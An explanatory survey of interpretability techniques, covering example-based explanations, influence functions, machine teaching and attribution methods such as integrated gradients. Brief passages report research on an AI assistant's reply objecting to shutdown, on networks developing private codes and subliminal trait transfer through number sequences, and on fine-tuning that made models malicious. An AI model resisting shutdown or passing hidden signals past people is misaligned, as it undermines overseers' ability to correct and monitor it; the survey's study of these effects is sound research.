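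Ordinary inputs are also easy to vary. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that responded to a misspelt variable name, "rihgt", in a Python program. When they varied the input, the feature responded to similar mistakes in two other programming languages and to code that divided by zero, but not to "rihgt" in an English sentence. They concluded that it covers many kinds of programming error rather than typing mistakes in general. Anyone who can read the test inputs can check this reasoning.

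However, a list of top examples can show that a unit responds to snouts but not that it responds to every snout, because the list leaves out any snouts the unit missed. Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring such misses. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's Golden Gate Bridge article in several languages, and the bridge feature was the most active one each time. Searching real photographs also can't show whether a unit responds to birds or to branches if the two always appear together.

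### Four kinds of example

"Explanation by example" can mean several things. Suppose a network labels a photograph "labrador". A researcher could show photographs that activate its snout-detecting unit, typical photographs of labradors, the photographs most similar to this one, or the training photographs that led the network to this answer. All four sets might contain labradors, so they are easy to confuse, but each explains something different.

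### Prototypes and criticisms

A prototype is a typical example that stands for many others. MMD-critic, a method that Been Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo published in 2016, chooses prototypes to summarise a dataset. It needs a similarity function k, which is close to 1 for two similar items and close to 0 for very different ones. It then looks for a small set of prototypes z that makes the following quantity small, where x stands for items in the dataset:

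MMD² = average k(x, x′) − 2 · average k(x, z) + average k(z, z′)

This is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two collections differ. The middle term lowers the total when prototypes resemble the data, and the last term raises it when they resemble one another. The program adds one prototype at a time, choosing whichever lowers the total most.

Typical examples alone can make a dataset look more uniform than it is, so MMD-critic also picks criticisms, which are items that the prototypes represent badly. It looks for items where this difference is far from zero:

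w(x) = average k(x, x′) − average k(x, z)

A large positive value means the dataset has many items like x and the prototypes include too few. For labradors, the prototypes might be yellow and black dogs standing on grass, and a criticism might be a wet dog in a lake.

Prototypes and criticisms can reveal gaps or odd groups in the data, but they provide information about a network only if the similarity function comes from that network. Even then, they show which items the network represents similarly, but not what its decisions are based on.

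ProtoPNet, a classifier from 2019, makes prototypes part of the decision. Each prototype is a list of activations that belongs to one class. The classifier compares it with every patch of a new photograph and keeps the best match, using the score

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where d is the distance between the patch's activations and the prototype, and ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite. A weighted sum of these similarities gives the score for each class. During training, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, so that people can look at it. The explanation then amounts to "this part of your bird looks like that part of this training bird".

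These comparisons determine the class score, which is a strength of ProtoPNet. But the network measures similarity in its own activations, so a person may not be able to tell whether it matched two patches on colour, texture or shape, and the patches may sometimes not look alike at all. The method also requires training a new classifier, so it can't explain one already in use.

### Nearest neighbours

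A nearest-neighbour explanation shows the stored examples closest to a given input. The result depends on how the researcher measures distance. If the measure compares pixels, a brown dog on a lawn may match a brown chair on a green carpet. If it compares activations late in the network, the neighbours are inputs that the network represents similarly. This can help diagnose mistakes, for example when all the neighbours of a misclassified dog contain a sofa.

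Neighbours do not show which examples shaped the answer, though. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) demonstrated this with a simple model that told handwritten 1s from 7s. For a test image of a 7, many of the training 7s had made the model less confident in the right answer, although similarity in pixels suggested that every 7 had helped and every 1 had hurt. The model treated these 7s as so unlike the test image that learning from them moved it away from the right answer.

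### Influence functions

The direct way to find out what a training example contributed is to remove it, train the model again and compare. This is far too slow to repeat for every example. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to deep learning, estimate the result without retraining:

I(z, t) = −∇L(t, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here z is a training example, t is the test input, θ is the list of the model's trained weights, and L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on an example.

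The gradient ∇L(z, θ) is the rate at which the loss on the training example changes with each weight. It is large when the model still does badly on that example, so outliers and mislabelled examples tend to have high influence. The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves around the current weights. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, reduces weight changes that would hurt performance on the other training examples and keeps those that would hardly affect it. The other gradient, ∇L(t, θ), converts the change in weights into a change in the loss on the test input.

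The result, I(z, t), is the rate at which the test loss would change if z counted slightly more in training. A negative value means z helped. Removing z from a set of n examples is the same as lowering its weight by 1/n, so the test loss should change by about −I(z, t)/n.

The same reasoning works for a model with a single weight that learns the average of ten numbers. If the average is 5 and one number is 14, the formula predicts that removing the 14 will change the average by (5 − 14)/10 = −0.9. The true change is −1, since the other nine numbers average 4. The estimate is slightly off because the formula extrapolates linearly from the effect of a tiny change, and the error shrinks as the dataset grows.

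Koh and Liang compared such estimates with actual retraining. The estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For a small neural network with 2,616 weights, the correlation was 0.86. Koh and Liang then studied a larger network that distinguished dogs from fish, retraining only its top layer. Some of the training images that most helped it recognise a particular fish were photographs of dogs. Presumably these photographs helped the network learn the boundary between the two classes.

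Influence functions can also trace a model's errors to the training examples behind them. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which of 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing most of the children from the data. Three of the four children who remained had returned, and the model made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. The problem was not obvious from the model's weights, since 14 of the 127 patient characteristics had larger weights than being a child. But the four children in the training set had 30 to 40 times as much influence as any other patient on the prediction for one of the children it got wrong.

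### Influence in large language models

A Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, so a model with 52 billion weights would need more than 10²¹ entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) handled a model of this size by treating the layers as independent and approximating each layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices.

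Developers also stop training large models before the loss reaches its minimum, so H may have no usable inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced it with G + λI, where G is a simplified measure of curvature, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. The score now estimates how the finished model would shift if it learned a little more from z while staying close to its present weights and outputs. Retraining from scratch without z could have a different effect.

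Grosse and colleagues looked for the training passages that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion weights, they included a science-fiction scene with a lonely computer and a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert. Influence was spread over many passages, which suggests that the model was not just copying a few of them.

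The scores were also surprisingly sensitive to word order. A passage had much influence only if words related to the prompt came before words related to the answer. Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the training data and did not cover the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

Passages that look relevant may not be the ones that influenced the model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this by training small language models with and without the sentences that showed a certain grammatical pattern or mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. They kept the test cases that only the model trained on the full data got right, then checked whether influence functions identified the removed sentences.

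On average they did, but the results varied widely by type of sentence. The researchers scored each training sentence by how much more it influenced the correct version of a test sentence than an incorrect one. For sentences like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring training sentences showed the right pattern. For reflexives such as "himself", the best figure was 30%, although a keyword search that ignored the model found the right sentences every time. For facts, it was at most 35%. With the most consistent method, two thirds of the top sentences for facts in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two things in the fact, such as Paris but not France when the fact was that Paris is in France.

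That may be partly true. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that mentioned both things, along with many about the rarer ones, accuracy on the facts that Wikipedia covered fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Models can often guess a fact from general patterns, so there may be no particular sentence that taught it. These were small models, each trained once, and larger ones may behave differently.

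Other recent results are mixed. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for sentences that teach a grammatical pattern without containing it. Removing the sentences with the highest influence scores reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random, which is good evidence that the scores capture something real. The retraining for this test took about 5,700 GPU hours. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), however, cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed training data or changed its weight.

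### Exciting a feature and teaching it

An input can excite a unit without having influenced what the network learned. Borowski and colleagues took their photographs from the validation set, which developers keep out of training, so those photographs could not have shaped the network. Conversely, the dog images that helped Koh and Liang's network recognise a fish would probably not excite a unit that responds to fins.

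*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) estimates which training examples made a feature respond as it does. It replaces the loss on the test input in the influence formula with the activation of a chosen direction v. Kowal and colleagues compared this method with a shortcut that needs much less computation, ranking the training examples by how strongly they activate v. The shortcut is the usual search for natural exemplars, applied to the training data. They point out that an example can rank highly because it resembles what the model already produces, in which case training on it would change little.

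They tested both methods on language models that had become more malicious after further training on data that was half harmless and half bad (dangerous medical advice, for example). Each method ranked the training examples using a direction associated with malicious replies, and the researchers retrained the models without the highest-ranked ones. The influence method worked best on all four datasets. The shortcut was about 20 times faster and did well when the bad examples resembled the malicious behaviour, but it sometimes failed completely when the bad examples were wrong answers to maths problems.

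On a real collection of conversations, however, the shortcut did best. A model trained on the 5% of conversations it ranked safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all of them. On a 0 to 100 scale for malicious replies, it scored 0.8, compared with 2.3 for the model trained on everything.

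## The case for examples chosen to teach

A photograph can activate a unit strongly, or have had a large influence in training, and still mislead a viewer about what the network has learned. Suppose a unit responds to dogs of every kind, but the four photographs that activate it most all show dalmatians. A viewer will probably conclude that it responds only to dalmatians, or perhaps to spots. Replacing two of the photographs with ones of a poodle and a husky would prevent this mistake, even though the new photographs activate the unit less.

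Advocates of pedagogical examples judge an explanation by what the learner concludes from it, so how typical an example is, or how strongly it activates a unit, matters only if it helps the learner infer the right concept. The best examples therefore depend on what the learner already believes and what they might confuse the concept with. Machine teaching is the study of how to find such examples by computer. It starts with a concept and looks for a small set of examples that will lead a particular learner, whether a person or a program, to that concept, whereas ordinary machine learning starts with examples and looks for a concept that fits them.

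### Two equations for teaching

A good teacher thinks about what the student will infer, and a good student thinks about why the teacher picked this example and not another. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, express this as two equations:

P_teacher(e|c) ∝ P_student(c|e)^α

P_student(c|e) ∝ P_teacher(e|c) · P(c)

Here e is an example, c is a concept, and P(c) is the student's prior, or how likely the student thought c was before seeing any examples. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need scaling to add up to 1. In the first equation, the teacher prefers examples that would make the student believe in c, and α sets the strength of this preference. At 0 the teacher picks at random among true examples of the concept, and at very high values the teacher always picks the best one. Shafto and colleagues kept α at 1. In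 the second equation, the student applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability that a teacher of each concept would show this example by the prior for that concept.

For a small case, take four photographs: two of dalmatians, one of a poodle and one of a husky. "Dog" covers all four and "dalmatian" covers only the first two, and the student starts out thinking the two concepts equally likely. A naive student assumes that examples come at random from whatever the concept covers. Each dalmatian photograph then has a probability of 1/4 if the concept is "dog" and 1/2 if it is "dalmatian". On seeing one, the student gives "dog" a probability of

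(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3

The poodle or the husky would raise this to 1, since "dalmatian" doesn't cover them.

With α = 1, a teacher of "dog" shows the four photographs in the proportions 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1. These add up to 8/3, so the teacher shows each dalmatian with probability 1/8 and each of the other dogs with probability 3/8. A teacher of "dalmatian" has two equally good photographs and shows each half the time. A student who knows all this and sees a dalmatian gives "dog" a probability of

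(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/2) = 1/5

The student sees the same photograph as before, but now takes into account that someone teaching "dog" would probably have shown something else. If the teacher then allows for this smarter student, the student allows for that teacher, and so on, the student's probability for "dog" falls to 1/7, then 1/9, and eventually towards zero, by which point a teacher of "dog" hardly ever shows a dalmatian.

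A photograph of a dalmatian is a poor example for teaching "dog" to a student who is also considering "dalmatian", because it fits both. If the student were choosing between "dog" and "poodle", the same photograph would rule out "poodle". A ranking of photographs by activation or typicality can't account for this difference, because it is the same for every student.

### How people choose examples

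Shafto and colleagues tested the model with a game in which 18 students saw a rectangle on a screen and chose points to help someone else work out where it was. Any point inside the rectangle is a true example, but two opposite corners are enough to fix its position. After an adjustment for area, 87% of the points students chose inside the rectangle were in the corners, and 97% of the points they chose outside it were close to its edge.

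Learners also used the idea that a teacher had chosen the points. When given two points inside the rectangle, they drew a rectangle with the points near its corners, but people who had picked the points themselves did not. The model did less well when one point was inside and the other outside, because only people who had already played the teacher drew the rectangle with the inside point towards a corner. Learners may therefore not always think through a teacher's reasons unprompted.

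Another experiment separated the effect of the examples from the effect of what people believed about their source. The 84 participants saw sets of three lines of different lengths and judged which other lengths belonged to the same category. Earlier participants had chosen some of the sets to teach the category, and the others were random. People who believed a teacher had chosen the lines drew the category more narrowly than people who believed the lines were random, whether or not they were right. This is a reason for anyone publishing example images of a unit to tell readers how they chose them, because the same images can suggest a narrower or broader concept depending on the caption.

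Rules with more parts need a different technique. Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, asked people to teach rules about strings of characters, such as "exactly five digits". Teachers often wrote a string that fitted the rule and then changed it slightly so that it no longer did. For example, they might follow 12345 with 1234, a near miss that shows where the rule stops applying.

Ouyang and Frank also built a program that assumed its examples came from a helpful teacher. It generally did better than one that didn't, and in one case it gave the right rule a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.25. The demonstration was small, with only three candidate rules each time, and the advantage disappeared when α was 1.

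When people can pick several examples, they seem to want a set that covers the category. In *What Makes a Good Example?*, Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026) showed 24 adults a range of imaginary creatures that changed gradually from one form to another, and asked them to choose one, two or three to teach the species. When choosing one, people most often picked the creature in the middle, though only in 26% of trials. When choosing three, they most often picked the middle creature and the two at the ends.

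Qiu and colleagues compared these choices with several rules that a computer could follow, using a vision network to measure how similar the creatures were. Picking the most typical creatures matched people badly, because it produces three nearly identical ones from the middle. A much better match came from choosing the set S that maximises

Σᵢ max sim(i, j), taking the best j in S for each i

which means that every creature in the category should have at least one similar creature in the set. Adding a bonus for differences within the set improved the match further in several cases. The study measured what people choose, not whether anyone learned better from it, but it does suggest that a row of the nine strongest photographs is unlike what a human teacher would put together.

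### When teacher and student are both networks

Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, wanted a neural network to learn to teach with examples. Their teacher network receives a concept and the student network's latest guess, then produces an example. The student guesses again, and the loss depends on how far the new guess is from the concept.

When both networks are trained together, they usually develop a private code. The loss is low whenever the student guesses "dog" for the concept "dog", even if the example isn't a dog. The teacher could send a giraffe for "dog" and a hippo for "Siamese cat", and a student that had learned this code would guess perfectly, but a person looking at the examples would learn nothing.

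A weakness of both equations is that they usually have many solutions. In the example with four photographs, the teacher could always use the first dalmatian to mean "dog" and the second to mean "dalmatian". A student who knew this would be right every time, and both equations would hold for the photographs in use. Shafto and colleagues avoid such solutions by always starting from a teacher who picks true examples at random.

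Theorists of machine teaching had worried about such "coding tricks" since the 1990s without agreeing on a definition. Milli and colleagues list several rules that these theorists proposed to prevent the tricks. One rule is that the student must still learn the concept from any larger set that contains the teacher's examples. Another is that the method must work whatever order the concepts or examples come in.

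Milli and colleagues changed the training procedure instead, splitting it into two steps:

1. Train the student on random true examples of each concept, then fix its weights.
2. Train the teacher to choose examples for this fixed student.

In the first step "dog" always comes with pictures of dogs, so the student learns the ordinary connection between the word and the pictures. The teacher can't alter that connection later. This amounts to applying the student's equation once and then the teacher's equation once.

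Holding the student fixed in the second step was essential. When the researchers trained the student on random examples first but then adjusted both networks together, the chosen examples were no easier to interpret than with joint training from the start. Repeating the two steps didn't help.

### Four kinds of concept

Milli and colleagues tried the method on four tasks, each with an obvious good strategy that a person might use. In each task, the teacher could give two examples. In the first, the rectangle game, the student found the rectangle with joint training, but the teacher's points had no clear relation to it. With two-step training, the teacher gave points close to opposite corners, as people do, although nobody had told it to stay inside the rectangle.

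In the second task, the concept was a distribution of line lengths with two peaks, just as "lamp" covers both desk lamps and floor lamps. The teacher learned to show one line from each peak. Two random examples come from the same peak half the time, so the student has to guess where the other peak is.

The third task used pictures of shapes that varied in size, colour, outline and border, with concepts such as "red" or "red circle". A good teacher picks two pictures that share only the properties that define the concept. For "red", the teacher network chose a large red square without a border and then a small red circle with one. Its examples matched this strategy 87% of the time, compared with 36% for random examples and 0% for joint training. The jointly trained pair had settled on a way of choosing examples that would mislead a person.

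In the fourth task, the concepts formed a tree taken from ImageNet's categories. To teach "ape", a good teacher shows two animals from different branches of the ape family, such as an orangutan and a siamang, because "ape" is the narrowest category that contains both. The two-step teacher did this every time for apes, parrots and cats. The jointly trained one never got above 20%, which was worse than random examples.

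These are strong results on whether the teacher's choices look sensible, but a network can learn things from examples that people can't see in them. A more recent case is subliminal learning in language models. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it, researchers tell one model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained only on those numbers sometimes shows a preference for cats too. Unlike Milli and colleagues' jointly trained pairs, these models never learned to communicate with each other.

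Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a way of training an existing model further that uses relatively little computation. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), published a few months later, found that the teacher and student need not share starting weights, training data, size or architecture. Either way, a network's success with a set of examples is poor evidence that people would learn the same thing from them.

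### What people learned from the examples

Milli and colleagues therefore tested two of their teachers on people. For the line lengths, 30 people saw two random examples of each of ten concepts, and another 30 saw two examples chosen by the teacher. Both groups then rated, from one to five, how likely each of five new lines was to belong to the concept. An answer counted as correct only if the person gave both of the lines that belonged a four or five and all the others a three or lower. Random ratings would meet this standard about 3.5% of the time.

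People who saw the teacher's examples got 18% of the concepts right, compared with 8% for those who saw random examples. The best individual scores were 70% and 20%, respectively. For the coloured shapes, 80 people saw two examples and then sorted four new pictures. Guessing would score 50%, and the average was 76% with the teacher's examples and 71% with random ones.

Both differences were statistically significant, but they are small compared with the 87% and 100% from the tests of strategy. In the line task, the difference may arise mostly because random examples leave out one of the peaks half the time. If people could succeed only after seeing both peaks, random examples would give about half the teacher's score, which is roughly what happened. The experiments with people also had no group that saw examples chosen by another person, or by a simple rule such as "show two that differ".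 They therefore show that the teacher's examples work better than random ones, but not that a neural network is needed to choose them.

Milli and colleagues think people did badly because their priors differed from the student network's. The network had learned during training that every line concept has two peaks. Many people seem to have assumed one peak, so when they saw a short line and a long line, they concluded that medium lines belonged too. With the shapes, they tended to give colour too much weight. The two examples that work best for the network may therefore be a poor choice for teaching people with different priors.

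This explanation fits the answers people gave, though the experiment didn't measure their priors or try to change them. Other studies found similar surprises. Some of Ouyang and Frank's learners concluded from example five-digit strings that the digits had to be in increasing order.

Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, measured how teaching is affected when teacher and student see items as similar in different ways. In their task, items sit on a grid with similar items close together, but the teacher's grid may be arranged differently from the student's. The teacher reveals one labelled item from each class and the student labels the rest. In experiments with 480 people and computer teachers, an error-free teacher with a badly matched grid (alignment 0.3) was about as useful as a teacher with a well-matched grid (0.8) that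 mislabelled 40% of the items.

A more accurate network is therefore not necessarily better at teaching people. The relation was also less clear when the classes were columns of the grid. Sucholutsky and colleagues suspect that people strongly expect classes not to form columns, and several people filled in other patterns, such as tilings. Matching the teacher's measure of similarity to the student's doesn't help much if the student has ruled out the right answer.

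The most serious difficulty for this approach is probably that it requires a model of the learner, since its main claim is that examples should suit the learner. A student network is easy to study because a researcher can run it on thousands of examples and record its guesses. With human learners, researchers have to make assumptions about what people find plausible, and small errors in those assumptions seem to matter a lot.

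### Making the network the thing taught

Milli and colleagues also gave their teacher the concept it had to teach. OpenAI's *Interpretable machine learning through teaching* (2018), which summarises the same work, describes a teacher that has "an intended concept to teach" and labels that connect concepts to examples. Such a teacher can explain to a person what an ape is, but not what another network has learned to treat as an ape. That network's concept of an ape may include bars and tyres if most of its training photographs came from zoos.

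To explain a trained network, researchers first have to find a concept inside it. They could, for example, pick a unit, label photographs by whether they activate it above some threshold, and give those labels to the teacher. The examples would then teach whatever the unit responds to, however odd. But the concept for the InceptionV1 unit that responds to both cats and cars has two peaks, and people got that kind of concept wrong with the lines. Someone who saw one cat and one car would probably look for something the two have in common. Researchers have since found concepts inside the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters using chess positions.

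Yang and Shafto (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, put the trained model itself in the place of the concept:

P_T(x|Θ) = P_L(Θ|x) · P(x) / Σ P_L(Θ|x′) · P(x′)

Θ is the model, or a part of it, and x is a small set of its training examples. P_L(Θ|x) is the probability that a learner who saw only x would arrive at Θ, and P(x) can favour certain sets, such as smaller ones. The sum runs over all possible sets x′. The formula gives a high probability to sets that would lead a learner to the same conclusions as the full training data. If the model has learned something false, the best examples are those that would teach the same mistake.

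This is the teacher's equation from Shafto's earlier work, with one round of reasoning instead of many. Yang and Shafto draw sets at random according to their probabilities, whereas most machine teaching looks for the single best set. The main obstacle is the number of possible sets. There are more than 41 billion ways to choose four images from a thousand, and each set requires an estimate of what the learner would infer from it.

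Yang and Shafto report an experiment in which a statistical clustering model had sorted images into its own categories. People who saw examples chosen by Bayesian teaching predicted those categories better than people who saw the images to which the model assigned the highest probability. This early result directly supports choosing examples to teach instead of showing the top of a ranking, but the model was simpler than a deep network. Yang and Shafto listed explaining a network's hidden layers among the problems still to solve.

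*Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a later study of a model built on a deep network. The method picks a few training images to convey the range of images that the model associates with a class, and the study tests whether they help people predict the model's classifications. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) reports larger experiments with people.

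In *XAI with Machine Teaching When Humans Are (Not) Informed About the Irrelevant Features*, Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues (2023) trained a convolutional network to apply logical rules, such as "contains an A and a B but no C", to pictures of letters at any size or angle. They then looked for examples that would teach people what the network had learned, assuming that people prefer the simplest rule that fits the examples.

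The researchers had to balance simplicity against faithfulness. Simple examples are easy to take in but may give people only a rough idea of what the network does, and a more faithful idea may need more complicated examples. In their experiments, people identified the rules more often from the chosen examples than from random ones. Logical rules over letters are a favourable case, though, because a computer can list the alternatives that a learner might consider. Nobody has such a list for a unit that responds to some mixture of fur, curves and eyes. The University of Bergen's *Machine Teaching for Explainable AI* project, which includes several of the same researchers, is trying to define simplicity for different kinds of data in a way that matches what people find simple.

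### Using a network to teach a visual skill

Other researchers use networks to teach people a skill, such as telling species apart, rather than to explain the network. Their work is relevant because it has to deal with real photographs and real learners. Some of their methods choose images that rule out as many wrong ideas as possible, as the poodle does in the example with four photographs. *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (2018) adds a visual explanation to each image, because a learner may see the right picture and still miss the part that matters.

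*L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) taught people to recognise four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion and two kinds of colon tissue. It used a network trained to resist adversarial changes, because such networks react to images more as people do. The network's logit for the correct class predicted which images people would find easy. The study also altered the images used for teaching slightly, by gradient ascent on the same logit. This is in effect a mild form of feature visualisation that starts from a photograph instead of noise. In one species of moth, it enlarged the spots on the wings.

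Learners began with easy, altered images and moved on to harder, unaltered ones. They then identified 60% of the moths in new, unaltered photographs, compared with 47% for people who had practised on random images. For skin lesions, the figures were 47% and 38%. Guessing would have scored 25% on both tasks. The first group also took about a fifth less time to finish the same number of practice images.

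Choosing images was almost as effective as choosing and altering them. People who saw unaltered images from the easier selection in shuffled order scored 58% on moths and 45% on skin lesions. The network's output for the right class is high for these images, so they are much like the top photographs for that output. Images that produce a high output can therefore be good teaching examples, at least for beginners, which supports the simpler method of ranking by activation.

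In the same experiment, strong alterations made the images of harmless moles all look like smooth, uniform blobs. This emphasises a real difference from melanoma, which tends to have an irregular border, but it hides how varied harmless moles are. Talbot and colleagues add that most of the skin images came from people with pale skin, so a learner could pick up the same bias. Qiu and colleagues consider it an open question whether wholly synthetic examples, optimised to show the structure of a category, could teach people effectively.

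## The case for attribution, concept vectors and interventions

Even well-chosen examples leave a person to infer what the network does. Researchers can learn this more directly by examining the network's computation. They can calculate how much each pixel contributed to the output, measure how sensitive the output is to a concept, or change something inside the network and see what happens.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

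In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman computed the gradient of a class score with respect to every pixel of an image. Activation maximisation uses the same gradient to change an image, but here the image stays fixed. Colouring each pixel by the size of its gradient gives a saliency map, which shows where a small change would affect the score most. Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

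The effect of a small change can be misleading, because a network's output may level off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises with x until both reach 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, although x is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. Similarly, if a network already gives "labrador" a probability close to 1, making the snout slightly clearer may hardly change the output.

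Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any signal. For photographs they used a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's output, xᵢ is one pixel value, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice a program averages the gradients at 20 to 300 points. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages ½. The attribution to x is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in the output.

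With two inputs, the method has to divide the credit. Take F = min(x₁, x₂), where x₁ is the evidence for a snout, x₂ is the evidence for fur, and the network is only as confident as the weaker of the two allows. The input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). Every point on the path has the form (α, 3α), so x₁ is always the smaller number. The gradient is therefore 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂:

IG₁ = (1 − 0) × 1 = 1

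IG₂ = (3 − 0) × 0 = 0

One attribution method gives the snout all the credit. A rival approach, Shapley values from game theory, switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each input's effect on the output. Here the output rises from 0 to 1 only when the last input switches, so each of the two inputs gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

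They chose their method by listing properties that any attribution should have, because they found that they could not tell from experiments whether the attribution or the network was at fault. For example, two networks that compute the same function should get the same attributions. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the claim that only integrated gradients had all the listed properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) repaired the claim in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. They gave four sets of properties, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods. This settles the mathematics, but people may still doubt that these are the right properties. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods with the usual properties tend to give similar attributions. If so, agreement between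 two such methods is weak evidence that either is right.

The best argument for integrated gradients may be that it has helped researchers find faults in networks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts how molecules behave and found that several atoms in a molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. This led them to a flaw in the network's design that made it treat all such atoms alike. In a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, they found that the name "charles" counted as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

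### The choice of baseline

A different baseline can reverse the result of the two-input calculation. If the baseline is (1, 0), the snout is already present, so only the fur changes. The output still rises from 0 to 1, but the fur gets all the credit. Both results are correct, but the first compares the photograph with no evidence at all, while the second compares it with a snout without fur.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) defends explicit baselines because they make clear what question is being asked. It also warns that a seemingly neutral baseline, such as the average state of a system, may be a state that never occurs.

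With a black baseline, black pixels in a photograph get no attribution, because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero for them. A labrador's black nose therefore gets none even if the network relies on it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the all-zero baseline "often pathological" and adds that the path from it begins among inputs unlike any in the training data, where the network's gradients may mean little. *FRInGe* (2026) describes the common remedy of averaging the attributions over many baselines drawn from real data.

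The choice of baseline can have a large effect on the results of integrated gradients. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested the method on 500 ImageNet photographs, using a score on which higher is better. The method scored 0.156 with an all-zero image as the baseline, 0.272 with an image of the average colour, and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

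Occlusion finds important regions of an image without using gradients. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the version that Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced in 2013. A program slides a grey square across a photograph in fixed steps, runs the network at each position, and records how much the activation or class score changes. The changes form a heat map. If the labrador score falls when the square covers the snout, altering that part of the picture caused the drop.

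Occlusion is slower than computing a gradient because the network has to run once for each position of the square. It can also miss a cue that appears twice. If either eye is enough for the network, covering one at a time won't change the output. The grey square is a choice of baseline, and the network may respond to it as an object instead of a gap.

Researchers often grade heat maps in a similar way. For the deletion score, they replace pixels with a baseline value, starting with those the map rates highest, and measure how fast the class score falls. For the insertion score, they start from an image made only of the baseline and add the highest-rated pixels first. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that the methods' ranking by deletion score depended heavily on the baseline.

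They proved that this happens even for a linear model. Integrated gradients and occlusion are among the best possible methods if deletion sets pixels to zero, but plain gradients are among the best if it adds random noise. For example, in a model with the output 3x₁ + x₂ and the input (1, 5), setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5, so x₂ looks more important. But adding a small amount of noise to x₁ changes the output three times as much as adding the same amount to x₂, so x₁ then looks more important.

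Insertion gave a steadier ranking, but only because about 80% of its score came from images very unlike the training data. It therefore mostly measured how the network handles unfamiliar images. None of the existing baselines Picard and colleagues tried both removed information well and kept the images natural. Filling the gap with a realistic background can also fail. If a network recognises huskies by the snow around them, a program that fills in missing regions will replace the snow with more snow, so the cue the network relies on remains.

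Their own proposal uses a feature visualisation method, MACO, to synthesise an image that produces activations as close to zero as possible just before the network's output. The image is then blank to that network, even if it doesn't look blank to a person. This improved the trade-off, but each network needs its own baseline.

### The 2018 sanity checks

A saliency map may look right only because it outlines the dog in a photo, which an edge detector could do without any network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what a network had learned. They replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, until nothing learned remained, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with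 those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Maps made from plain gradients changed a lot when layers were randomised, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to make a coarser map. But guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. Someone using it to debug a network could see a sensible outline of a bird even if the network had learned nothing.

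The results for integrated gradients were harder to interpret. People could still make out the bird after several groups of layers had become random, but many pixels' attributions had changed sign, and the correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost at once.

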